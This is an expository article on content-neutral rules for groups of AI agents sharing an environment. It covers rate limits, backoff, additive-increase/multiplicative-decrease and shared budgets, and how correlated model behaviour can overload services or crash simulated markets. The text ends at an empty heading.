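# Rate limits, interaction norms and participation protocols for groups of AI agents

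## Agents sharing an environment, and rules that leave content alone

Rate limits, interaction norms and participation protocols are rules for places where many AI agents work at once, such as an online service, a codebase, a market or a forum. They determine which agents may act, how often and in what order, but not what an agent says or decides.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent handles one product line, has its own rate limit, and may place supplier orders of up to $50,000. The company accepts at most $250,000 of unhedged risk per trading day across all fifty agents. Normally the agents buy at different times for their own reasons, and the total stays below the company's limit. But when an alert about a supplier's prices makes it sensible to buy immediately for every product line, all fifty agents buy. Each order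 follows the rules, but together the orders exceed the company's limit, as they did in every run of Mohammadi's simulation.

An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions in a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the steps of this loop. The program plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. In most current agents, a large language model does the planning. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The fifty purchasing agents share one principal. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is at the other extreme. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) counted 106,916 owner accounts behind its agents and found only eight with more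 than one agent.

Agents share an environment when one agent's actions change what another finds there, even if they never exchange messages. Companies that spoke to Reid and colleagues in 2026 rarely built systems of agents designed to coordinate, but different employees' assistants already encountered each other in shared documents, calendars and codebases. These conversations covered only a selection of firms, so they illustrate the situation but don't show how common it is.

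### Four forms of destructive interference

Destructive interference is a loss caused by the combination of several agents' actions, each of which would be harmless alone. An agent that deletes a customer database by mistake does not cause destructive interference, because the deletion would be harmful even if no other agent existed.

Overload of a shared resource is the simplest form. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that shares a daily quota of paid calls to an outside service. Each agent gets further with its task by making another call and gains nothing by holding back. The quota runs out well before it resets, and work stops for every agent, including those that made few calls.

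Agents collide when they try to use the same resource at the same time. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two personal assistants, working for different users, that both try to book the same accommodation for the same date. In a codebase, two agents might edit the same file, and the later save would overwrite the earlier one. Locks guard against this, but they can cause deadlock, a state in which every agent waits for something another agent holds. For example, if one agent has locked the first of two files and is waiting for the second, while another has locked the second and is waiting for the first, neither can proceed. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, note that testing often misses such errors. A system can run correctly a thousand times and then deadlock the first time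 two steps happen in an unlucky order.

Agents can keep prompting one another to reply even when no single message is objectionable. *POIROT* (2026) describes a system in which agents consult one another about where a joint task went wrong and then vote. Each agent can call its language model at most eight times, a limit whose stated purpose is to prevent endless consultation. An agent that reaches the limit without voting is told to vote immediately. The limit is the same for teams of three and twelve agents.

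The purchasing agents illustrate the remaining form, the correlated trigger, which is an event that makes many agents choose the same action at the same time. Unlike in ordinary overload, average demand may look safe. Reid and colleagues sketch a case involving consumers' shopping agents and a few insurers or energy retailers. One seller cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. If the seller responds to the rush by raising its price, the rise is another trigger, and the same agents move together to whichever seller is now cheapest.

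The four forms overlap in practice. A burst on one trigger can drain a shared pool, and agents that collide and retry at once can overload the service. The forms also cut across the better-known classification in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is unwanted cooperation, as between sellers in a market. A deadlock can count as miscoordination or conflict, because it can stop two agents of one company or two agents of rival companies. Collusion fits the four forms poorly, because the agents coordinate successfully but their coordination harms others.

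### Three families of rule

A rate limit addresses overload by capping how many actions an agent may take in a given time. Moltbook's API, for example, accepts roughly 100 requests a minute, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). Related devices include backoff, shared budgets and circuit breakers. Backoff means waiting longer before each new attempt after a refusal or a collision. A shared budget counts the actions of a whole group toward one total, and a circuit breaker slows or halts activity once a measured quantity passes a threshold. Shared budgets and circuit breakers are the natural candidates for cases where one event prompts many agents to act at once, because the agents can together produce a burst even if each stays under its own limit.

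Limits can also change over time. The prompt for trading agents in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) caps purchases of newly launched coins. The cap starts at 0.01 ether (a cryptocurrency) per purchase, rises by 0.01 every five minutes and ends after fifty minutes. The prompt also requires each agent to take exactly one action per tick. These two rules limit how much one agent can buy in the first minutes after a launch, when every agent has the same news, but they don't limit the agents' combined purchases.

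An interaction norm is a shared rule for how agents deal with one another, such as a rule that sets whose turn it is, who may hold a lock, or when to stop replying. Turns and locks are meant to prevent collisions, and rules about the order in which agents take and release locks can prevent deadlock. When each reply prompts another, agents need a rule for when to stop.

A participation protocol is the set of steps and conditions an agent must meet to enter and remain in a shared environment. On Moltbook, as Zerhoudi and colleagues describe it, an agent registers with a single call to the platform, and a human then verifies it through email and a post on X. The effect of entry conditions is mostly indirect. They can limit the number of participants, and they establish the identities to which other rules apply. A limit of 100 requests per agent achieves little if one party can pose as a thousand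 agents, known as a Sybil attack.

Any of these rules can be an enforced limit or a written norm. The environment blocks actions that break an enforced limit, whereas a written norm is text that agents receive and may or may not follow. For example, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, a file of standing instructions for agents that run on the open-source OpenClaw software, directs an agent in a group chat to stay silent when someone has already answered, but this instruction does not block an agent that replies anyway. A rule can also take both forms. The system enforces the coin cap, and agents also read in their prompt that it is a hard limit, so they can avoid wasting their one action on an order that would be rejected. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that hard constraints changed agents' behaviour immediately, while agents mostly ignored general advice.

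### Testing for content neutrality

A rule is content-neutral if someone can apply it without reading what an agent says or judging what it decides. A practical test is whether someone could tell that an agent broke the rule from a log that records who acted, when, what kind of action it was and how large, but none of the text.

Three common controls do not leave content alone. A content filter has to read messages to decide which to block. A central planner decides which agent does what, as in coding products where one agent starts several workers and assigns each part of the job. Chopra, in *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI*, a lecture slide from Lancaster University, aptly calls this kind of orchestration "conceptually single agent". The planner replaces the separate decisions that a turn-taking rule presupposes the agents will make. Detailed instructions, such as a standard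 operating procedure for answering refund requests, also determine the substance of what the agent does.

Four harder cases show where the line runs.

A cap on newcomers' posts leaves content alone, because applying it requires only the time an agent joined and a count of its posts and comments. In February 2026, Moltbook introduced a cap that allowed an agent three posts and twenty comments in its first 24 hours.

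A ban on cryptocurrency promotion does not leave content alone, because somebody has to read a post to know whether it promotes a coin or complains about one. Moltbook had such a ban for its general forum: "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam in m/general". Counting keywords does not solve the problem. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found at least one cryptocurrency-related keyword in 55.5% of 137,485 Moltbook posts, but one of the keywords was "MOLT", which appeared in 44,094 posts and is part of the platform's own name.

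An operator can enforce a fixed speaking order without reading the messages, because the log shows who spoke after whom. The order may still bias the outcome. Reid and colleagues recommend varying the order in which agents contribute to a joint decision, because later speakers can anchor on the first contribution.

The rule "Reply only if you have something to add" fails the test, although it looks like a rule about timing. The platform doesn't have to read anything, but the agent must judge the content of its own reply, and any outsider checking compliance would have to make the same judgement. OpenClaw's template has a similar rule, which tells agents to respond when "adding clear value" and stay silent if the reply would amount to "yeah" or "nice". The template also limits an agent to one reaction per message, which serves much the same purpose and passes easily. An interaction norm that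 fails the test can often be replaced with a cruder one that passes.

The weakest part of the test is the phrase "what kind of action". A log that separates purchases from sales seems harmless. Mohammadi also wants to distinguish a cancelled draft order from a completed order and from a signed long-term contract, since each leaves a different loss once every means of recovery has run out. Such a system still reads no messages, but the finer the categories become, the closer the rule-maker comes to judging decisions, and the more the system depends on whoever assigns the categories.

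### Why leave content alone

Content-neutral rules do not require agents to agree on goals. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict where the principals' interests diverge. A rule on who goes first can work even when two assistants competing for one room still have conflicting goals.

Rules that leave content alone can be enforced without reading the agents' messages. Principals may have good reason to keep those messages private, and there can be too many to read. Tomašev and colleagues expect that human oversight in real time will often be impossible when agents make thousands of decisions in an instant. Rules based on meaning are also hard to apply consistently because meaning can shift. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), messages between language-model agents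 drift in meaning over successive rounds even when no single step contains an obvious error. This drift doesn't affect how a limit of eight calls is applied.

The same rule can cover agents from different makers, whose inner workings the operator may never see. Computer scientists have relied on this for decades. The actor model of 1973 treated each program as an opaque endpoint that reacts to messages, and the Linda system of 1985 let programs coordinate through a common space without naming one another. Bollig and colleagues apply the approach to language models. Their notation specifies which agent sends a message to which, and when, separately from what the models produce. They then generate a program for each agent from this plan, and the programs cannot deadlock, whatever the models output. The guarantee covers only the structure of the exchange, so in their example, a protocol for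 reaching consensus on a diagnosis, the agents could complete every step in order and still agree on the wrong disease.

When rules ignore content, a cap limits useful posts as much as junk, and a queue delays an urgent request behind trivial ones. Somebody can make an exception, but that usually means reading the request.

### The argument in four premises

The case for content-neutral rules depends on four premises. When all four hold, such rules can prevent or at least reduce destructive interference.

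1. The harm depends on the volume, timing or order of the agents' actions.
2. The rule-maker can measure that volume, timing or order.
3. The rule-maker can tell the participants apart.
4. The agents comply, or the environment can make them comply.

Premise 1 holds almost by definition when agents exhaust a shared pool of resources or deadlock. It is weaker when a few actions account for most of the danger, because fifty cancelled drafts and fifty signed contracts give the same count. It fails when a single message does the damage, as a malicious instruction can.

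Premise 2 is easy to satisfy for the owner of a single service, who sees every request. In a market or on the open internet, the relevant total may not be recorded anywhere. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when many users and organisations control the agents, there may be no party with access to the global state.

Premise 3 is doubtful on at least one large platform. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports that Moltbook neither enforces nor verifies the authenticity of its agents, so an observer cannot determine whether an account is run by an autonomous agent, an agent under human direction, or a person typing. A per-account limit can still work without that information, but not if one party holds a thousand accounts.

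The difference between enforced limits and written norms is clearest in Premise 4. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint does not protect a shared resource, because when one organisation configures its agents to hold back, others soon take what it left. If they are right, written norms are weakest where principals compete, and operators in those settings need the power to refuse an action.

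## Rate limits and backing off under load

An environment that can refuse actions needs a rule for when to do so. A common one is the token bucket. The bucket holds up to b permits and gains new ones at a steady rate of r per second. Each action uses one permit, and if the bucket is empty, the environment refuses or delays the action. An idle agent can therefore save up at most b permits.

At most b + rt actions can get through in any period of t seconds, because each action uses one permit, the bucket holds at most b permits at the start of the period, and at most rt more arrive before it ends. The rate r therefore limits the long-run average, and b limits the size of a burst. With b = 10 and r = 1, an agent that has been idle can act ten times at once and then once a second, but never more than 70 times in a minute.

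The "tokens" in "token bucket" are permits, but the word also refers to the short pieces of text that language models read and write and that providers charge for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the two meanings by recommending a token bucket that limits the text tokens used per minute by all the agents sharing an API key (the credential by which a provider recognises a customer). One long request then takes thousands of permits.

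Windows are an alternative to buckets. A fixed window counts actions and resets the count to zero at the start of each minute. It needs only one stored number, but under a limit of 60 a minute, an agent can act 60 times in the last second of one minute and 60 more times in the first second of the next. The reset also lets every waiting agent resume at the same moment.

A sliding window with a limit of 60 actions per minute counts the actions of the past 60 seconds each time a new one arrives, so no 60-second period contains more than 60. It must store the time of each action, and it still allows all 60 in a single second. A token bucket that holds five tokens (b = 5) and adds one per second (r = 1) allows at most 65 actions per minute, but only five at once.

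### How overload reduces useful output

Rate limits matter more because overload can make other requests fail as well as leaving some unserved. On a shared radio channel, for example, extra transmissions ruin those of other stations. In the ALOHA network, which Abramson described in 1970, each station sent a packet of data whenever it had one. If two packets overlapped, neither arrived intact, and each station tried again after a random wait.

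Let G be the average number of packets, new and repeated, that stations start sending in the time one packet takes. A packet survives only if no other station starts sending during it or in the packet time before it, a window of two packet times. If stations start at random and independently, the probability of this is e^(−2G). Throughput, the fraction of channel time that carries intact packets, is therefore G·e^(−2G), which peaks at about 0.18 when G is one half.

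*ALOHA Packet System With and Without Slots and Capture* (Roberts, 1972) analyses a rule that divides time into slots one packet long and lets stations start sending only at the beginning of a slot. Packets then collide only if their stations pick the same slot, which halves the period in which a packet is vulnerable to collision. Throughput becomes G·e^(−G) and peaks at about 0.37, when G is one. The rule doubles the channel's capacity without requiring anyone to read packets or rank stations.

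Even with slots, the channel can be overloaded. When stations send an average of three packets per slot (G = 3), most packets collide and throughput falls to about 0.15 packets per slot.

Roberts also warned against running the channel at its peak, where it is unstable. A small rise in the traffic G causes more collisions and therefore more repeats, which raise G further. He suggested a load at which each packet needs two transmissions on average. For a slotted satellite channel, this gives a throughput of 0.347, which is still about 94% of the peak.

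These formulas don't apply to an API, because simultaneous requests don't destroy each other there. An API can refuse excess requests and keep serving others at full capacity. Its useful output falls when it uses that capacity on requests that don't produce a usable result.

### Retry storms

The lecture slides *Dealing with Metastability* give the example of a service that can handle 11,000 requests a second and normally receives 10,000. Callers try each request up to three times. For three seconds, the service receives an extra 3,000 requests a second.

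Suppose first that refusing excess requests uses none of the service's capacity, and that callers retry one second later. The service turns away 2,000 requests in the first second, 4,000 in the second and 6,000 in the third. Then the spike ends, and the spare capacity of 1,000 requests a second clears the backlog within six seconds.

Now suppose the service puts every request in a queue. Callers give up after half a second and try again, but their abandoned requests stay in the queue. When the spike ends, 6,000 requests are waiting, which is about 0.55 seconds of work, so callers start giving up and their second and third attempts join the queue. Soon the service is receiving three copies of every request, or 30,000 requests a second. It is still working at full speed after the spike, but it delivers almost nothing because callers have stopped waiting for the requests it completes.

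*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term metastable failure for an overload that persists after its trigger has gone. A system is stable if it recovers from temporary overloads by itself. It is vulnerable if it can handle its normal load but a trigger can cause a lasting failure, as with the service above, which receives 10,000 requests a second and has capacity for 11,000. The paper identifies the root cause as the feedback loop that sustains the failure, rather than the trigger, and Brooker (2021) considers this uncontroversial in his blog post on the paper. In the example, removing the spike does not end the overload. Fresh requests would have to fall below about 3,700 a second for three copies of each to fit within the capacity.

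Operators often accept this vulnerability for the sake of efficiency. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

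Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of them. Outages lasted from 1.5 to about 73 hours, and in over 55% of cases engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by dropping requests. The sample contains only incidents severe enough for a public report, and the researchers often had to judge from sparse descriptions whether a failure was metastable. The study is good evidence that retries can keep a system down, but it can't show how often this happens. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, says that such failures are rare and that ordinary safeguards handle the vast majority of faults.

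### Growing and random delays

*ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a retry storm among requests to language models. When one provider fails, a router sends all its traffic to a second provider, which may accept only 15 requests a minute. When a hundred requests arrive at once, the second provider accepts a few and refuses the rest. Each refused request is retried after exactly two seconds, so the provider receives nearly 50 attempts a second, in synchronised bursts.

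According to *ContinuityBench*, this bombardment never lets the limit reset. That must depend on whether the provider counts refused requests against the quota. If it does, the bombardment can last indefinitely. A token bucket that counts only accepted requests would still let 15 through each minute and clear the hundred in about seven minutes.

The remedy in *ContinuityBench* is exponential backoff with jitter, in which the delay doubles after each refusal and includes a random amount. Doubling alone would keep the requests in step, so they would arrive together after two seconds, then four, then eight. Randomness alone would spread them out but still leave about 50 attempts a second. With both, the proxy stopped crashing, and the full evaluation run (N = 750) finished without a dropped connection.

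Doubling the delay works without anyone knowing how many others are waiting. The average delay has to reach 400 seconds to bring a hundred waiting requests down to 15 attempts a minute. A delay that starts at two seconds exceeds that after eight doublings.

Many programs stop retrying after a small number of attempts. The *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), which tests agents on financial research, allows eight retries with growing, random delays. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025), a system in which four language models reason together, allows three. A low limit protects the service but makes the task more likely to fail. Having no limit is worse. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of design faults in software built on language models, lists unlimited retries and missing timeouts as a fault because hung requests tie up resources and raise costs.

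These limits are usually set in the code around the model, so they do not stop the model itself from repeating an action. In the *Finance Agent Benchmark*, conversations that grew too long for the model's context window usually did so because the model kept calling the same tool without success. If the surrounding code can also retry each of those calls eight times, every call the model makes can turn into nine attempts.

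Random delays can also help before the first attempt. Charapko (2024) describes an application whose clients all ran a resource-intensive database transaction at the same moment each day, which was enough to stop the database from working even without retries. Agents that start a daily job at midnight could cause the same problem, and a random offset of a few minutes would spread their load.

### Additive increase and multiplicative decrease

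Backoff governs what an agent does after a refusal, but not how fast several agents should send requests while the service is working, especially if none of them knows its capacity or how many others are using it. Chiu and Jain studied this problem for computer networks in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (1989). In their model, users share one resource. After each round, the resource signals to all of them whether it is overloaded, and each user then adjusts its own load.

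In a comparison of rules that add or subtract a fixed amount with rules that multiply by a fixed factor, the best combination was additive increase and multiplicative decrease. Users add a constant to their sending rate when there is room and cut it by a constant fraction when the system is overloaded.

In a simple example, two agents share 100 units of capacity. A starts with a load of 10 and B with a load of 80. Each adds one unit per round, and both halve their load whenever the total exceeds 100.

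| Cut | A and B before the cut | A and B after the cut | Gap after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 and 86 | 8 and 43 | 35 |
| Second | 33 and 68 | 16.5 and 34 | 17.5 |
| Third | 41.5 and 59 | 20.75 and 29.5 | 8.75 |
| Fourth | 45.75 and 54.5 | 22.875 and 27.25 | 4.375 |

The gap between the two agents starts at 70 and halves at every cut. Between cuts it stays the same, because both agents add the same amount. After seven cuts it is below one unit, although neither agent learns what the other is doing.

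The other rules do not equalise the shares. If both agents subtracted a fixed amount at each overload, the gap would stay at 70 unless one of them reached zero. If both grew and shrank by constant factors, B would always have eight times as much as A.

Chiu and Jain measured fairness with the index (Σxᵢ)² / (n·Σxᵢ²), where x₁ to xₙ are the loads. The index is 1 when all loads are equal. In the example, it rises from 0.62 to 0.99 after the fourth cut. A cut does not change the index, because it multiplies both loads by the same factor. The index rises during the additive phase because one extra unit is a larger proportional gain for the agent with the smaller load.

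Halving wastes capacity, since the total swings between about 50 and 100 units. A cut of one tenth would keep it above 90. The gap would take about 33 rounds to halve instead of 25, so the smaller cut looks attractive as long as overloads are small. But if demand jumped to 400 units, halving would bring it back to 100 in two rounds, while cuts of a tenth would take fourteen.

The result depends on both agents cooperating, unless the environment can force them to cut. Suppose B keeps adding one unit per round and never cuts, while A still halves at each overload. After A's first cut, A has 8 units and B has 86. After its fourth, A has 3.25 and B has 95, because B takes up the capacity that A gives up. If B held steady at 80 instead, A would move between roughly 10 and 20 units.

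Even agents willing to back off can end up with unequal shares. Gorinsky and Vin (2002) write in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms* that assuming all users get the same feedback is well known to be unrealistic. An API typically refuses only the request that exceeds its limit, so one agent may get the signal while another doesn't. If A received every refusal, it would lose its share just as if B had refused to cut its rate. Chiu and Jain acknowledged that delayed or uneven feedback could undermine convergence, and left those cases for further study.

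### HiveMind

Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language-model agents in *HIVEMIND* after some of their own agents failed. In April 2026 they ran eleven coding agents at once on one Anthropic API key. Three failed, two from reset connections and one from a server error. Each had already used about 45,000 tokens, and that work was lost because a coding agent usually can't recover when a call fails mid-session. They say all eleven would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart.

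HiveMind is a proxy, a program that passes requests between the agents and the provider, and it requires no changes to the agents. It caps how many requests can be in progress at once and adjusts the cap by additive increase and multiplicative decrease. The cap rises by 0.5 at each update while the average response time stays within a target, which is two or three seconds for the main cloud providers. The cap halves if responses become slower than the target or the provider returns an error.

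The proxy also tracks the provider's limits, queues requests by priority, gives each agent a token budget and stops traffic briefly when too many requests fail. When a request is refused or a connection breaks, the proxy retries it, so the agent just gets a slower reply.

In Chiu and Jain's model, each user controls its own load. HiveMind instead sets one cap for the whole group, so an agent behind the proxy can't refuse to cut its load. Chiu and Jain's proof of fairness doesn't apply to HiveMind, because the cap determines only how much the group sends, while the queue determines whose request goes next.

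Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind on a mock server that imitated a provider's limits, delays and errors. Their mock agents made a series of calls and stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from.

| Scenario | Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Injected errors | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
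| Ten agents | 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| Twenty agents | 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| Fifty agents | 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| Replay of the April incident | 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| Stress test | 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| Latency spikes | 10 | 60 | None | 100% | 0% |

The runs with HiveMind took longer, since the proxy spread the requests over time, but far more agents finished.

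Retries account for most of this improvement. When Agyemang and colleagues turned off parts of HiveMind in the replay scenario, seven of the eleven agents died without retries, and nine died with only the cap on simultaneous requests left on. One died without additive increase and multiplicative decrease, and none died with the full system. But the full system had lost two of eleven agents in the main comparison on the same scenario, so a difference of one agent is within the variation between runs and is not clear evidence that additive increase and multiplicative decrease helped.

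The evaluation also omits an obvious comparison with agents that retry independently after growing, random delays. Agyemang and colleagues argue that independent retries would arrive together and hit the limit again. That is true when delays are fixed, but randomizing them is meant to spread the retries out.

HiveMind's retry delays are less random than they could be. Before retry k, the proxy waits for a base delay times 2^k, plus a random amount no larger than the base delay. With a base of one second, requests that fail together still return within one second of each other after a 32-second wait. Once the delay reaches its maximum, the formula removes the random part. Choosing the whole delay at random, between zero and the maximum for that retry, would avoid both problems. Clustered retries do limited damage in HiveMind because they have to pass through the same cap as other requests.

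In tests on two real model servers running locally, the proxy added less than three milliseconds per request. The tests couldn't show a reduction in failures, because those servers queue requests internally and all ten agents finished with or without HiveMind. Agyemang and colleagues did not test the proxy against a commercial provider with strict limits. They also ran it on only one machine, so it could not have controlled agents on other machines that used the same key.

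### Choosing what to count

Request limits suit services whose requests use about the same amount of computing resources, but agents' requests vary enormously. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its conversation at each step and sends the whole conversation to the model every time. Its first call contains 2,000 tokens and its fiftieth contains 100,000. The fifty calls contain 2.55 million tokens in total, but a request counter records only 50 requests.

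Agents also act in bursts. A coding agent may send nothing for several minutes while its tests run, then start ten searches at once. A low per-minute limit delays this harmless burst, but a limit high enough to allow it also lets an agent continue at that pace all day. With a token bucket, an operator can allow a large burst and still set a low average rate.

A per-minute limit can miss slow, steady waste. An agent that repeats a failing call every ten seconds makes six calls a minute, well below a limit of 60, but 8,640 calls a day. Two agents that keep answering each other slowly can also stay under the limit. Catching these loops requires counting calls over the whole task or day.

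Counting text tokens comes closer to measuring the work a model does and is still content-neutral, but the length of a reply isn't known in advance. HiveMind counts tokens after each response, warns an agent at 85% of its budget and stops it at 100%, so an agent at 99% can start a long call and overshoot. *From Debate to Equilibrium* checks before sending, and delays or splits a request that might exceed the shared quota. This check is reliable only if every reply has a maximum length, which *LLM Code Smells* recommends setting anyway.

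The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts depending on the model. Agyemang and colleagues list prices per million input tokens ranging from $0.80 for Anthropic's Haiku model to $15 for Opus. An agent that moves its simple steps to the cheaper model saves money, but each token still counts the same toward a token limit.

Model use and tool calls can both be measured in money. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calculates a task's cost by multiplying the input and output tokens at each step by their respective prices, then adding the results and the price of each tool call. For example, if input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15, ten steps with 20,000 input and 1,000 output tokens each cost $0.75. With 2,000 input tokens per step, the same number of requests costs $0.21.

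A spending limit is the best of these units for stopping a slow loop of paid calls, and it is easy for a principal to understand. But it is a poor way to protect a server, because a discount lets an agent send more requests within the same limit without making the server faster. An agent can also overload a company's internal database without paying for queries.

When capacity for parallel work is scarce, it is natural to limit the number of running tasks. In *SPOQ*, Carbowitz and Kumar (2026) tested a scheduler that runs independent coding tasks in parallel. In simulations with no limit on parallel work, it was up to 14.3 times faster than running the tasks one at a time. On a local model server with two slots, the speedup was 1.4 times. Allowing more requests would not have helped, because the server could run only two calls at once.

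A cap on running tasks also reduces the rate of new calls when the service slows down. With five slots and calls that take ten seconds, agents complete one call every two seconds. If calls start taking twenty seconds, that rate halves without anyone changing the limit. But a call that hangs keeps its slot until a timeout frees it, and a looping agent can occupy a slot all day. Operators who want to protect both the service and the budget therefore need at least two limits, one on how many tasks run at once and another on each task's total spending.

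## Why limits on each agent do not limit the group

If each of N agents may send L requests a minute, the group may send N × L. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, ten agents can send 600 and a thousand agents can send 60,000. If the service can handle 1,000 requests a minute, the limit protects it from ten agents but not from a thousand.

An operator can cap the group's total at T by limiting each of its N agents to T/N. This works however the agents behave. But the operator has to lower every limit when an agent joins, and active agents can't use the capacity that idle ones leave. With a thousand agents on that service, each could send one request a minute, even if only five of them had anything to do. The operator could instead set each agent's limit well above T/N and rely on most agents being idle at any moment.

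### Averages and correlated triggers

Suppose a thousand agents each send a request in 1% of seconds, for an average of ten requests per second. If the agents act independently, more than 30 requests will almost never arrive in the same second, so a service that can handle 30 per second looks safe. Now suppose all the agents respond to the same event, which occurs in 1% of seconds. The average is still ten and each agent's record looks the same, but the service receives a thousand requests in those seconds and none in the others.

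Most groups lie between these extremes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for how much the average action of a group varies:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's action and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' actions. As the group grows, the first term shrinks but the second stays the same.

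The same relation gives an effective number of agents, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the group's. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of a thousand agents varies about as much as the average of ten independent ones, and adding more agents can't raise the effective number above ten. In the example, the standard deviation of requests per second would be about 32 instead of 3.

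### How alike copies of a model are

Agents that run on the same language model are likely to behave in correlated ways, and several recent experiments measure how strongly. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name a city, a colour and ten other things, 50 times each. Two runs of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. When the instructions rewarded only different answers, two runs of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people.

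The second test is closer to the problem of agents that should avoid interfering with each other. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found the same weakness in two-player games and attributed it to the two copies having the same information and reasoning, so that nothing makes them choose differently. The figures may overstate the problem for newer models, since Ballestero and colleagues collected their data in November 2025 and models trained to reason step by step did better. DeepSeek-R1, for example, matched itself only 11% of the time when rewarded for differing.

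Different models agree less often. In the same experiment, pairs of different models matched 37% of the time without incentives and 9% when rewarded for differing. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) gave shopping agents the same products and found that market shares depended heavily on which model did the buying.

Different models' errors are still considerably correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between two runs of the same model. At 0.91, thirty copies of a model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimators.

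More capable models don't seem to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern in how seven models responded to 64 trading scenarios. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which used the card game Hanabi, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 all misjudged a teammate 1.66 times as often as expected from the model's accuracy and the difficulty of the case. Two smaller models showed no excess.

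Agents that share a model do not always act alike. In the simulated asset markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026), agents on the same model made noticeably different price predictions. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) cites an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language-model agents followed the herd less than human professionals had, because they relied more on private information. Copies of a model are therefore most likely to act alike when they also receive the same information, such as a public alert.

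All these experiments measure what agents choose, but a correlated trigger also depends on when they act. Fifty agents that all decide to buy do little harm if they buy in different weeks. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) separates the two effects in a simulation of automated investment advice. When most clients use one provider's model, the agents' opinions vary like those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are. But spreading the clients evenly over ten providers did not reduce market-wide sell-offs. Agents acting on their opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, whereas the sell-offs came from automatic risk rules that reacted to the same price movements on the same day. Giving the rules different settings reduced the severity of the worst sell-offs by 52%, and spreading each trade over five days reduced it by 24%.

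One model may take most of the actions even in a group that mixes models. Li and Bandyopadhyay ran simulated markets with five agents from each of three families of small models. When they added explanatory text to an announcement of layoffs, the share of orders placed by the Mistral agents, a third of the group, rose from 17.5% to 57.4%.

### A crash within every agent's limit

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, show how suddenly a group can become dangerous as it grows. They first asked three recent models how they would trade a holding of 300 shares in various situations, with a position limit of 600 shares. Then they simulated a market of agents that made each decision as often as the models had. Although no agent exceeded its own limit, one fake headline about an investigation made the price fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150,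 92% with 200 and every run with 300.

Two hundred agents held only 60,000 shares in total. The same market could absorb a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes with a price fall of 2.6%. The agents caused a larger fall with fewer shares because each sold its whole holding in one order, and all the orders arrived within four minutes.

A tighter rule, under which every agent split its sale into four orders, stopped 200 agents from causing a crash, but 400 still caused one in every run. Mixing the three models instead made no difference to 200 agents, which still crashed the market in 92% of runs. Having each agent decide at its own interval of one to ten minutes cut crashes among 400 agents from all runs to 13%, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs.

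Identical limits can even trigger a crash. Wang and Saxena also tested a stop-loss, a rule that sells an agent's holding once it has lost 3%. The rule makes sense for a single investor, but in 400 of 450 simulated shocks it made the price fall by more than half, as each wave of sales pushed more agents past the threshold.

It would help if agents anticipated a rush and held back on their own. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) tested this with language models that shared a limited resource. The models coordinated no better than people or simple baseline programs.

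### Fifty purchasing agents

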